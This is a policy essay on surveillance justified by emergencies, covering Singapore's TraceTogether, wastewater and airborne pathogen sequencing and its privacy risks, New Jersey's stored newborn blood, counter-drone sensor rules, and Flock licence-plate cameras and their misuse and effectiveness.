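The government issued what Fortune (2021) called a rare apology but kept police access to the data. MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a January 8 statement on the website of Singapore's digital ministry, admitted the government's error and announced a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime. Parliament passed the law in February. Requests had to come from an officer of at least inspector rank and go through the Criminal Investigation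 Department, and using the data for a lesser offence became a crime. A gap remained for trials that combined serious and minor offences, because the government thought it unfeasible to separate the evidence.

Whether this was function creep depends on what the law is compared with. It narrowed the police's legal powers, since they could previously demand the data in any criminal investigation. But compared with what the minister had told the public, it opened the data to a new use. The opposition leader, Singh, told parliament that some people would have accepted police access for serious crimes if the government had told them about it from the start.

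Police had made no further requests by April 2022, despite fears that they would make many, according to *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* by the home affairs minister, Shanmugam (2022). The new law may have discouraged them, or a log of nearby phones that lasts only 25 days may seldom help detectives who can also get camera footage and telephone records.

Later that month the health ministry stopped all uploads of the Bluetooth data, according to its *TraceTogether Data* (2023). But the government kept people's registration details for almost two more years so that it could restart the system quickly if a dangerous new variant appeared. In January 2024 ministers decided that the system was no longer necessary. Under the 2021 law, that decision meant the government had to stop collecting contact-tracing data and delete what it held, which it had done by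 February 1, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

Singapore deleted its contact tracing data except for the data from the murder case, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. In *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency*, Chng (2024) called for an audit of the deletion, which seems reasonable after the earlier promise.

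### Apple and Google's alternative

In June 2020 Singapore decided against using an alternative system, the exposure notification that Apple and Google had added to their phones in May, according to a timeline from SMU, a university in the city. Health authorities could use it to build apps that warned people who had been near an infected person. The phones checked for contacts themselves, so there was no central list of who had met whom.

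The countries that did use it closed their apps with little fuss once the emergency had passed. England and Wales shut theirs in April 2023, and American states shut theirs around May, when the federal health emergency ended.

Both this system and TraceTogether lost their purpose when governments stopped tracing contacts. TraceTogether closed despite a more centralised design and a law that allowed police access, so the privacy design does not by itself explain this clean ending. The design made more difference while the systems were running, because TraceTogether held data that Singapore's police could request. The privacy design may also have made closure simpler, since no police investigators would object to losing access and there was no central archive of contacts to delete.

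### Do emergency powers recede?

Civil libertarians often compare emergency powers to a ratchet, which turns only one way, because each crisis gives the executive more power and it never gives all of it back. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) reply that this theory doesn't explain what lets powers rise in a crisis but stops them from falling later, or why the people who consent to emergency measures don't foresee this. They think that technology and population change explain the long growth of executive power better than emergencies do. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook opposite trends, such as the expansion of individual rights.

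Posner and Vermeule also question whether lasting change is bad. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), a later reply to a critic, they credit the American Civil War with the end of slavery and the Great Depression with social security. Vermeule (2008) asks whether executives gain more power in emergencies than rational legislators would give them. Showing that they gain power isn't enough, since some increase may be justified.

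The sceptics are right that these powers can be withdrawn. The NSA even ended its bulk collection of internet metadata while it was still secret, after breaking the court's rules and concluding that the programme was of limited value. But the routes described above supply at least part of the missing mechanism. Fear fades after an attack, while the archive, the budget and the legal precedent remain. The bulk collection of telephone records lasted about 14 years, and Congress ended it only after a leak had made it public. Section 215 also does badly on Vermeule's test, because most legislators had no chance to openly debate the power the executive was taking. This suggests that surveillance powers often last long after they have stopped being justified.

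These precedents can't show how often that happens, because all three measures eventually closed. Section 702, the law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages, is a better comparison because Congress has renewed it several times. The Board that found little value in the telephone records judged Section 702 useful. That suggests a measure's survival depends heavily on whether the agency running it still wants it. The NSA had lost interest in the telephone records before the law expired, and Singapore's police had hardly used TraceTogether, so nobody with much influence lost anything when these programs closed. The parts that survived, such as the murder file and the exception for older investigations, were those that somebody still needed.

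Section 215 had an expiry date from the beginning, but this helped less than publicity did. Congress kept postponing the date while the NSA valued the programme. Publicity brought in people who could ask whether the programme worked. An agency's continued interest in a programme isn't a good measure of its public benefit. For example, a police force might value a camera network for catching shoplifters long after concern about drones had faded.

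Singapore's ministers could close TraceTogether, the country's Covid contact-tracing system, because they judged that the near-term risk of a severe outbreak was low. It is much harder to tell when the danger of an AI-assisted attack has passed, because new models keep appearing and a quiet year could mean either that the threat was small or that the monitoring worked.

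## Biosensors, wastewater testing and genetic sequencing

Biological monitoring usually records less about each person than cameras or network logs do. A sewage sample from a large city mixes the waste of hundreds of thousands of people and includes no names. This privacy protection comes mostly from the number of people sampled together, so it weakens as health agencies extend sampling from treatment plants to hospitals, aircraft and single buildings.

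### From a sample to an alert

Sewage programmes typically collect water as it enters a treatment plant, often combining small amounts taken over 24 hours into one sample. Other programmes collect waste from aircraft toilets, pull air through a filter, or ask volunteers for nasal swabs and pool them before testing.

The laboratory can then run a targeted test, usually PCR (polymerase chain reaction), which copies a specific stretch of a virus's genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but someone has to choose the virus beforehand. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in the sample. A sequencing machine produces millions or billions of short sequences, called reads, and software compares them with the genomes of known organisms.

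Researchers can search a metagenomic file years later for things that nobody had in mind when they took the sample, whereas a PCR result covers one virus on one day and is of little use for anything else. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) considers this flexibility an advantage. Its *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes PRISM, a programme that covers the sewage of about 25 million people in England, and sums up the programme's aim as "sample once – test many". The same sample can be used for disease control, biosecurity and tracking drug-resistant microbes.

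The largest public archive of this kind comes from CASPER, an American network of university laboratories and the non-profit SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) reports on 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people, with about a billion read pairs per sample. The network detected H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle, as well as West Nile virus and measles.

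SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* explains how the data becomes an alert. Software flags any read that matches a list of dangerous pathogens. It also looks for chimeras, reads that join sequences not normally found together, which can be a sign of genetic engineering. Another program then examines the genetic material around the suspicious read. SecureBio used this method to find an engineered cytomegalovirus, which was harmless and came from vaccine development at one of the sites. The find is good evidence that the method can work on real sewage, but it also shows that testing sewage can reveal what a nearby research group is doing.

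People used to review every flagged read, but the volume of data was becoming too large for them to manage. Frontier AI models now handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%, according to SecureBio. The network's fastest warning so far took seven days, from a sample on March 9, 2026, to a March 16 call to a local health partner about measles.

Officials have to decide how to respond to an alert. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system flags an unexpected respiratory virus in the sewage of three large American cities as a possible new threat. The virus differs by 15% from any known influenza. The center argues that without agreed procedures and trained staff, such a system could become "an expensive data generator". Officials also can tell little from a citywide alert about where to look next, so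 the obvious response is to sample smaller and smaller areas.

### How the size of the crowd changes the result

*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* calculates how much sequencing it takes to notice a virus. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, from SecureBio's detection team (formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory), combined sewage data from four earlier studies with estimates of how common each infection was locally. When 1% of the population caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, between 0.4 and 240 reads in every billion came from the virus, depending on the study. Differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of that range.

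The number of reads that a laboratory needs each week is roughly:

**reads needed = T ÷ (A × c)**

Here *T* is the number of viral reads that counts as a detection, *A* is the share of reads that come from the virus for each 1% of people infected, and *c* is the percentage infected so far. With a threshold of 100 viral reads and the most favourable study's *A* of 240 in a billion, detecting the virus by the time 1% of people have been infected takes about 420 million reads a week (Grimm and colleagues, using unrounded inputs, get 430 million). Detecting it at 0.01% takes a hundred times as many. The yearly cost for one site rises less steeply, from $144,000 to $1.98 million, because sequencing is cheaper in bulk. In the least favourable study, it rises from $11.8 million to over $1 billion.

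The table applies the same formula to smaller groups of people sharing a drain. It assumes one infected person and a billion sequencing reads, and uses results from the most favourable study.

| People sharing the drain | One case as a share of them | Viral reads expected in a billion | Reads needed for 100 viral reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.024 | 4.2 trillion |
| Town of 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.4 | 42 billion |
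| Dormitory of 500 | 0.2% | 48 | 2.1 billion |
| Household of 4 | 25% | 6,000 | 17 million |

With a billion reads a week, the laboratory would detect the virus in the city after about 4,200 infections and in the dormitory after two. The dormitory result also narrows the location to one building. A household result is close to a medical test on a particular person, who may not have agreed to it.

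Monitoring small catchments is expensive, however. Covering a million people with dormitory-sized sites would take 2,000 sites at $144,000 each per year, or $288 million in total. These sites would detect an outbreak at five cases per building. A single city-wide site would cost $1.98 million and detect an outbreak after 100 cases. For now, this price difference probably protects household privacy better than any written policy, but sequencing is getting cheaper, and PCR for a single known virus already costs far less than sequencing.

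Large catchments also have a security advantage. Some software looks for sequences that become suspiciously more common over time, and *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth* finds that this approach benefits from a large and consistent population, because random variation can hide the trend. Nauta, McManus and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance*, simulated Danish sewage and found that virus readings varied even when the number of infected people stayed the same. A jump in one building's reading may therefore come from a single person who sheds a lot of virus, and a university could end up locking down the building because of random variation.

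The formula gives averages for a virus that needs 100 reads to be detected. A few reads can be enough for a familiar virus. SecureBio reports that CASPER once detected what was apparently the only measles case among more than a million people, but SecureBio doesn't know how many cases CASPER missed.

Aircraft wastewater comes from a small group of people whose names are on a passenger list. Health agencies are interested in it because long-distance travellers spread new diseases quickly. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, writes that detection can depend less on who contributes to a sample than on how many other microbes obscure the viruses. In early results from SecureBio's work with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), human viruses made up a much larger share of sequencing reads from aircraft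 wastewater than from city sewage.

The policy proposal *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, from rebuilding.tech, would have laboratories pool travellers' samples for anonymity and remove human data, but also publish details such as the flight or airport of origin. Publishing the flight number would weaken that anonymity, because it narrows the source to a few hundred people whose names and seats the airline has on file. Naming only the airport would expose almost nobody. Epidemiologists would sometimes need the flight number to trace an outbreak, but they could request it after an alert, so laboratories would not have to publish it every time.

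### What the sequences reveal about people

A virus's genetic sequence can reveal information about its host. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps in sewage downstream from an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain that the United States doesn't use, so SecureBio concluded that it probably came from someone vaccinated shortly before flying in. Nobody could identify that traveller from a city's sewage, but the same result from a small office would identify a colleague if they were the only one who had just arrived from abroad. Grimm and colleagues analysed sewage data containing reads that their software assigned to HIV. Such reads would be far more sensitive if they came from a household's drain.

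Human DNA is the more obvious worry. In *Inadvertent human genomic bycatch and intentional capture raise beneficial applications*, Whitmore, McCauley and colleagues (2023) first analyzed water and sand they had collected in Florida to study sea turtles and their diseases. Every sample contained human sequences, about 1.8 million read pairs in total. Several samples from the wild contained almost as much human DNA as turtle DNA.

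The team then deliberately looked for human DNA and found it in rivers and creeks near towns in Florida and Ireland, in footprints on a beach, and in the air of rooms where people were working. They found none in empty rooms or in sand from an island closed to the public. The longest fragments, from room air, reached 148,969 DNA letters. In one water sample, a standard method for concentrating the protein-coding parts of human DNA raised the human share of reads to 48%.

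The sequences showed genetic ancestry, which matched the known participants in the footprint and room-air tests. They also contained seven mutations linked to conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Whitmore and colleagues did not identify any individual, but they think identifying people is likely to become possible, even in mixed samples, if researchers concentrate the most informative parts of the genome.

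Forensic scientists have had less success so far. *Forensic identification using airDNA* points out that Whitmore's team amplified DNA regions unsuitable for forensic identification. Earlier attempts to get a usable profile from air mostly produced mixtures, partial profiles or nothing, with one exception. Police trying to find out who was in a room would currently do better with camera footage or DNA from a used drinking glass.

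Identification is much easier when a sample comes from one person. Tomofuji, Sonehara and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of the personal information from human genome reads*, took sequencing data from the stool of 343 Japanese people and tried to match each sample to the right person's genetic record. On average, only about 0.5% of the reads were human, which is too few to reconstruct a genome, so the researchers added up weak evidence into a score. Wherever a read covered a spot where people's DNA commonly differs, they checked how well it fitted each person's record. They then compared the total with the score an unrelated person would be likely to get.

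The method correctly matched 320 of the 343 people, or 93.3%. It produced three false matches among 117,306 wrong pairings, all three between relatives. With a threshold strict enough for a database of 100 million people, it still matched 294. The method needs a genetic record to compare with, so it can't identify someone who isn't in any database.

Laboratories usually try to delete human reads before they share data. Tomofuji and colleagues tested several filtering programs and found that two sometimes left more than 1,000 human reads in a sample. A third removed more but sometimes still left enough for a match when the original sample was unusually rich in human DNA. Even perfect filtering might not prevent identification. *A comprehensive overview of microbiome data in the light of machine learning* describes earlier research that used only people's microbes to pick individuals out of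 groups of hundreds, with over 80% accuracy a year later.

These results don't carry over directly to sewage. If 0.5% of a billion reads from a city of a million people were human, each resident would contribute about five. In a dormitory of 500, each would contribute about 10,000, more than many of the stool samples contained, although being mixed with the other 499 residents' reads would make them harder to analyse. In a household of four, the figure would be 1.25 million. The real numbers are probably lower, because laboratories looking for viruses use methods that favour viral material.

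The privacy risk is very small when a health agency uses PCR to measure a virus in a large city's sewage, and still small when it sequences all the genetic material in the sewage but filters out human sequences. The risk is serious for samples from single homes, and for swabs or blood that a laboratory stores under a person's name.

### The record of BioWatch

The United States has more than two decades of experience with air sensors. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up BioWatch, which draws air through filters in large cities. Public health laboratories test the filters for a short list of possible weapons. According to OMB's *Homeland Security Biowatch Program*, the system runs around the clock, and the federal government manages it with local operators.

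How often BioWatch has given false alarms depends on what counts as one. *1 Bil Later DHS Pulls Plug on Faulty BioWatch System*, from the conservative advocacy group Judicial Watch, puts the system's cost at $1 billion. It also quotes the Department of Homeland Security, which responded to press reports of frequent false alarms by saying that laboratories had run more than 7 million tests without a single false positive. Both accounts could be right. If a filter catches a bacterium that lives naturally in the local soil, a laboratory that detects it has made no error, but city officials deciding whether to evacuate a station would still call it a false alarm. Even one misleading result per million tests would have produced seven alarms, and because attacks are so rare, probably all of them would have been false.

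It is also unclear what the system would detect. An official from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told Federal News Network that even after a decade of use, information about what the current equipment could detect was "actually pretty limited". By then DHS had cancelled a planned third generation of the system. The department's inspector general later found that BioWatch lacked nationwide coverage and could detect only a limited range of threats, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Identifies Shortcomings In DHS Bio-Threat Detection Program*.

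The next plan to replace BioWatch was Biological Detection for the 21st Century, or BD21. GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* describes a combination of sensors and software that would look for anomalies in the air and give faster warnings. Defense Daily's *Local Health Officials Share Concerns With New DHS Biodetection Plans* reports that local health officials told Congress the military technology under consideration was outdated and worried about its false alarms. DHS later paused the programme to reassess it, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

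BioWatch has provided little security for its cost, but its targeted tests reveal almost nothing about passers-by. The room-air experiments suggest that its filters may hold human DNA, so a replacement that sequenced everything on them would need privacy rules that BioWatch has largely not needed.

### New programmes and their missing rules

AI is now part of the official case for some of this monitoring. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, made AI a priority after a public meeting in June 2026. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the commission warns that language models can give meaningful guidance on engineering pathogens, and recommends investment in disease surveillance and better screening of DNA orders. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also includes biological monitoring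 in a wider plan that covers the risks of AI models.

DHS has done the most to act on this argument. Its research arm is expanding its detection technology in response to the rise of AI and new biological threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments*. The department is testing about 16 detection technologies in New York's subway with state and local teams, and is considering Austin, Miami and Seattle as further sites. In September 2026 it also offered prizes worth up to $999,990 for algorithms that can find threats in metagenomic data.

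Other programmes are justified mainly by older arguments. The CDC has asked Congress to fund Biothreat Radar, a system with metagenomic monitoring at ports of entry, to catch emerging diseases before they enter the country. The system didn't appear to exist yet when the health secretary cited it as an achievement, according to NOTUS's *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn’t Appear to Exist*. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes that the government spend up to $100 million a year on a national sequencing system as the centrepiece of Biothreat Radar, and use frontier AI models to analyse the results.

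England's PRISM looks for a wide range of diseases, from norovirus to Lassa fever. It is receiving £3 million in new funding over two years from the UK Integrated Security Fund, and UKHSA lists biosecurity among its purposes. The agency plans to extend monitoring to hospitals and busy places such as transport hubs, and to explore air sampling. Most of these programmes would make sense without AI, since natural outbreaks are reason enough to watch for new viruses. That makes them easier to justify, but also unlikely to end if fear of AI-assisted weapons fades.

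Public bodies don't hold all of the data. CASPER's partners and SecureBio collect and sequence the samples, mostly with philanthropic money, and put much of the data in a public archive, where police and companies can download it without a warrant or licence. A rule on access would therefore affect only the stored samples and unpublished files. SecureBio's nasal swab programme in Boston, which has collected over 16,000 swabs, runs under a protocol from an ethics board. In *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning*, SecureBio promises to remove human genetic material before publication.

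Biobot, a private company, tests sewage in hundreds of American communities and ran a metagenomic programme during the 2026 World Cup. It has also expanded into opioid monitoring, according to *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026). Drug measurements can help a health department decide where to send treatment, but they could also help police decide which neighbourhood to patrol. Neither use requires anyone's DNA, so filtering out human reads would not prevent police use.

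Specific rules on these uses are hard to find. UKHSA's blog post on PRISM describes the pathogens and planned sites but does not mention police access or commercial reuse. In June 2026, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) was still urging the US government to set clear policies on privacy, data stewardship and oversight as genomic surveillance grows. It also reported that federal funding had fallen to about $155 million for 2026, with $70 million proposed for 2027. In March, two senators introduced a bill to expand wastewater monitoring through grants, according to Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*. If public funding keeps falling, the laboratories will have more reason to look for paying customers.

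### New Jersey's newborn blood

Police have already used a public health sample in a criminal case. New Jersey takes a few drops of blood from every newborn to test for serious diseases, and used to keep the leftover blood for 23 years. In 2022 it emerged that state police had used a baby's stored blood to help charge the baby's father with a crime, according to Trellis' *Judge Dismisses Parents’ Constitutional Challenge to New Jersey’s Retention of Newborn Blood*. The father's own sample was not in the collection, but a child inherits half of its DNA from each parent, so a stored sample also exposes relatives who never gave one.

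Parents sued in November 2023 with help from the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm. They argued that keeping the blood without consent was an unreasonable seizure under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. The firm's *New Jersey Genetic Privacy* says the state believed it could sell the blood, give it to police or hand it to the Pentagon. This is the plaintiffs' account of the powers the state claimed, and it doesn't show that the state used all of them.

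The state announced reforms in June 2024, which the parents considered too modest, according to the Institute for Justice (2024). The attorney general limited police requests to "genuinely exceptional circumstances", subject to review by the state's Division of Criminal Justice. Police now generally need a warrant or subpoena from a court, whereas a routine grand jury subpoena might have been enough before. Health officials say they don't share identified samples with outsiders unless the child's parents approve. But the parents contesting the policy object that these protections exist only as agency policy, which officials could change without a vote in the legislature, according to Biometric Update's *Parents renew fight against New Jersey’s storage of infant biometric identifiers*.

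A federal judge dismissed the case in August 2025. She noted that New Jersey's law on consent for genetic samples makes an exception for newborn screening, and thought the legislature should decide on limits for police. Bills to set such limits had stalled. Parents in Michigan had won a similar case in 2023, but an appeals court reversed that ruling, according to Law360's *NJ Parents Keep Fighting State Over Storage Of Babies' DNA*. The New Jersey parents filed an amended complaint in October 2025 (DiFilippo, 2025, *Parents renew challenge of NJ's practice of storing baby blood spots*).

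Newborn blood reveals far more than sewage because each sample comes from one child and the state can link it to a name. New Jersey collected the blood for a purpose that almost everyone supports, and no statute specifically barred detectives from asking for it. A health agency that stores named swabs, or sewage from a single building, could still face the same request.

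## Cameras, microphones and drone detectors in public places

Cameras, microphones and radio receivers in public places record a particular person, car or drone at a known place and time, unlike citywide sewage tests.

Police want more of these sensors because a drone can fly over the bollards, fences and checkpoints that protect crowds on the ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists fears that drones could be used to attack public events with bombs, gunfire or poison gas, and notes that criminals already use them to fly drugs, weapons and phones into prisons. Cheap autonomous drones would increase the danger, because one person could launch many at once and jamming the link to the pilot wouldn't stop a drone that steers itself.

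The official figures mainly cover more ordinary flights. Federal agencies recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around American World Cup venues by June 20, 2026, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). The tournament began on June 11, so this is about five a day for each of the 11 host cities. A hobbyist filming a stadium counts the same as an attacker, so the total shows how often police have to guess a pilot's intentions, but not how many pilots meant harm. Congress has provided $500 million for state and local governments to detect and track drones. California's emergency services office awarded Los Angeles $9.77 million for counter-drone projects, according to Cal OES's *Notification of Subrecipient Allocation* (2026).

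### What each detector picks up

Most drones exchange radio signals with a controller. A receiver can pick up these signals, and software can often work out the drone's model, its serial number and the pilot's position. If the receiver also captures the video link, police see whatever the drone is filming, which might be someone's garden. Many consumer drones use the same frequency bands as Wi-Fi, so a badly configured receiver can collect signals unrelated to drones.

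American aviation rules require most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position, and the position of the controller or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive this broadcast, but only the authorities can look up the owner's name. Radar uses reflected radio waves to track a drone's flight path, but does not identify anyone. Cameras and infrared sensors help tell a drone from a bird, and microphones pick up the sound of its rotors.

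| Detector | What it records about lawful pilots | What it records about bystanders | Can it find a drone that sends no signals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio interception | Drone's identifier, pilot's position, sometimes video | Stray signals, and anyone the drone is filming | No |
| Broadcast identity | Identifier, position of pilot or take-off point | Nothing | No |
| Radar | Flight path | Very little | Yes |
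| Cameras | The drone, sometimes the pilot's face | Faces, clothing, number plates | Yes, in clear view |
| Microphones | Rotor noise | Speech, unless the device deletes the sound at once | Yes, at short range |

An autonomous drone on a preset route may transmit nothing, and an attacker has no reason to broadcast an identity. Detectors that intercept radio signals or read broadcast identities therefore work best on hobbyists, photographers and careless criminals. If police take the threat from AI seriously, they have to buy radar, cameras and microphones. Of these, cameras and microphones record the most about people who have nothing to do with drones.

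### Who may intercept a drone's signals

Police who intercept a drone's signals may break American wiretap law. In 2018 Congress exempted the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security when they were protecting certain sites, letting them track drones without prior consent, as Donohue (2025) explained in Senate testimony. The SAFER SKIES Act, signed in December 2025, gave similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. It also widened the federal power to apply whenever "necessary to enforce the law", according to the Congressional Research Service. Over seven years, Congress openly expanded a power to protect particular sites into a general policing power.

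The Code of Federal Regulations' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement*, a rule that took effect on July 1, 2026, sets the conditions for local agencies. Officers who only detect drones and warn their pilots take a free online course. Those who jam, seize or destroy drones in flight need hands-on training from the FBI, usually a two-week residential course. The FBI's centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies by the day the rule took effect, so many local forces will probably be able to detect drones long before they can stop them.

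The rule sets fairly strict limits on what police can do with intercepted signals. They may collect only what they need to detect or stop a drone. Once they decide a drone is harmless, they must delete its control signals as soon as practicable. They can keep other control signals for at most 180 days, unless they need them for an investigation, a lawsuit or a continuing security operation, or another law requires them to keep them longer. They can't send the signals to another force for an unrelated case, such as a burglary, unless that force could have lawfully obtained them another way. But prosecutors can use evidence that police come across by chance during a lawful operation.

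Agencies that knowingly act against a drone without the required federal coordination risk fines of up to $100,000 per violation, but a breach of the privacy provisions brings no such fine. Federal officials can respond to a breach by auditing the agency or suspending its certification. The rule also gives people no new right to sue if police intercept their signals.

A larger gap is that the rule doesn't cover cameras, infrared sensors, microphones or radar data. Unless state or local law forbids it, a city can keep those recordings indefinitely, stream them live to other agencies and share them with the private owner of a power station. The local power to intercept signals ends on December 31, 2031, according to the federal communications regulator (FCC, 2026), but no such deadline applies to cameras bought to watch for drones. The privacy limits are therefore strongest for signal interception,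 the method that autonomous drones can most easily evade.

The jamming may also affect bystanders. In August 2026, CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC for explicit safeguards against interference with lawful communications and suggested starting with a closely monitored pilot, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

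The European Union has no single counterpart to the American rule. Its aviation law requires many drones to broadcast similar details, along with the operator's registration number. Each member state decides who may intercept or jam drone signals. A 2016 directive on police data covers personal data from any sensor, including cameras and microphones, and a separate law restricts live face recognition. The directive sets no common deletion deadline like the American 180 days, and it doesn't cover national security work. But it requires an independent authority in each country to supervise the police, and it lets people complain to that authority or go to court. A bystander on a drone detector's video would probably be better protected in Europe, though the United States gives lawful pilots a firmer deletion date.

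### When cities connect their cameras

Drone detectors are too new to show what happens when cities pool their data, but licence-plate cameras have been in use for longer. Police adopted them to fight car theft and other ordinary crime, not AI-related threats. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). Each camera photographs passing vehicles and records the plate, the vehicle's appearance, the place and the time.

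The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) puts the total at more than 20 billion scans a month, according to Common Dreams' *'Get the Flock Out'* (2026). The US has very roughly 290 million vehicles, so the average is about 70 scans per vehicle per month, though a city commuter's car is scanned far more often than a farmer's. Together, 70 sightings can show where a driver works, worships and sleeps, rather than just that the car passed a particular junction.

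In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, used the network to look for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy, as 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* first reported. The officer searched more than 83,000 cameras on 6,809 networks, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal, and recorded the reason as "had an abortion, search for female", according to EFF. A narrower search had covered 17,684 cameras and one week of data, while the larger one went back a month, according to EFF findings quoted in Daily Kos' *Texas Sheriff abused interstate Safety search in abortion case illustrates system abuses* (2025).

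The sheriff said her family feared she might bleed to death. But documents EFF later obtained show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and consulted prosecutors about possibly charging her. The Dallas Observer reports that she had taken the medication two weeks earlier. It also carries a statement that she was never charged or under criminal investigation. The documents make it hard to believe that her safety was the only reason for the search. Whatever the motive, one officer could search cameras that thousands of other communities had installed for their own purposes.

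On May 14, 2026, the FBI's intelligence directorate asked companies to sell it "near real time" license plate data from across the country, covering 75% of locations, according to a news report reposted on SoylentNews. The contracts could last five years and cost up to $36 million. Agents could search by a partial plate, or by a vehicle's make and model. 404 Media's *The FBI Wants to Buy Nationwide Access to License Plate Readers* reports that the purchase would probably let the FBI follow vehicles without a warrant. Flock says that more than 40 courts have considered plate readers and overwhelmingly found that police need no warrant to use them in public places, according to The Western Journal's *Hawley Launches Investigation Into Flock Over Surveillance Concerns* (2026). SOFX's *FBI Pursues $36 Million License Plate Network Despite Bipartisan Pushback* reports that a House committee blocked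 a bipartisan amendment that would have limited the cameras to collecting tolls.

Some of the data already reaches federal servers. *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data* (Koebler, 2026) describes an anti-drug programme from the 1980s, overseen by the White House, that pools plate records from local police and gives other agencies access to them. Cities in Georgia must sign an agreement with the programme before they can put plate readers beside state roads. Even if a city council forbids its police to share data with immigration officers, it could still lose control of the data through the programme.

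### Misuse, mistakes and new controls

Nearly 50 police officers have been charged with or accused of using Flock for unauthorised purposes, many of them to follow partners or relatives, according to a Washington Post count cited by The Spokesman-Review. Prosecutors say a Milwaukee officer looked up his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times, each time giving "investigation" as the reason. Senator Josh Hawley wrote in a letter quoted by The Western Journal that the company's audit system missed the searches and that a private citizen found them on a public website.

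Errors can be dangerous too. In August 2026, police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint because a Milwaukee police employee had failed to remove an outdated alert on her car. Even when a camera reads a plate correctly, armed officers can stop the wrong person if the alert list is out of date. Flock counts fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts, but that leaves out errors nobody reports.

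Flock announced new controls that month and now advises police to keep data for seven days instead of 30. At the average rate above, that means about 16 stored sightings per vehicle instead of 70. Existing customers can keep their old settings, and the ACLU recommends keeping data for only 48 hours. A seven-day limit on every network would have ruled out the month-long search in Texas.

Another new control lets a community block searches for particular offences. It might not have stopped the Texas search, because deputies had a death investigation open and could have given that as the reason instead. Flock will also require case codes and automatically suspend users whose searches look abnormal. Its audit tool helped Savannah, Georgia, identify improper searches, after which the police department fired four officers and two civilian employees. A campaign group counted more than 50 agencies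 or communities that cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or switched off their cameras in the first eight months of 2026.

### What the cameras have achieved

The most persuasive police argument for plate readers is that they help find kidnapped children. According to Cybernews' *FBI wants Flock access, Claude’s a snitch, and AI sets food prices*, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, says that agents take a picture of a suspect's car to the companies that run plate readers, ask where it went, and have saved children "over and over again" this way. He gives no figures, but the method is plausible, since police know which car they want and need to find it quickly. Those same conditions make the argument stronger for fast searches of recent data than for keeping a month of everyone's journeys. Patel's account also shows that the FBI can already get help case by case, so to justify standing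 access it would have to show that asking each time causes delays or leaves cases unsolved.

Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* credits the company's products with helping to solve 700,000 crimes a year, or 10% of reported crime in the United States. Detectives might have solved some of those cases without the cameras, so this count can't show how many extra crimes police solved because of them.

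Studies with comparison groups are more informative. In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams report that their 2026 working paper found vehicle theft fell about 11% in the year after police installed the cameras, relative to similar agencies without them. Other property crime didn't fall as much, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation. The share of vehicle thefts that police solved rose by about 16%. The same increase would raise the 2023 national rate from 8.2% to only about 9.5%. Flock supplied data for the study but didn't fund it, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study*.

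Results from single cities are weaker. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police appeared to get better at solving car thefts and robberies, but the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance after researchers accounted for differences between cases, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, police solved more shootings, but chance could explain the increase. A more sophisticated analysis did find fewer shootings there. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025), the Atlantic City study, notes that only a few rigorous evaluations exist.

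The evidence for a modest effect on car theft is therefore fairly good, but it has little bearing on drones. Plate readers work well when police already have a plate or a description to search for. Police usually have both for a stolen car, but they would have neither for a homemade drone on its first flight.

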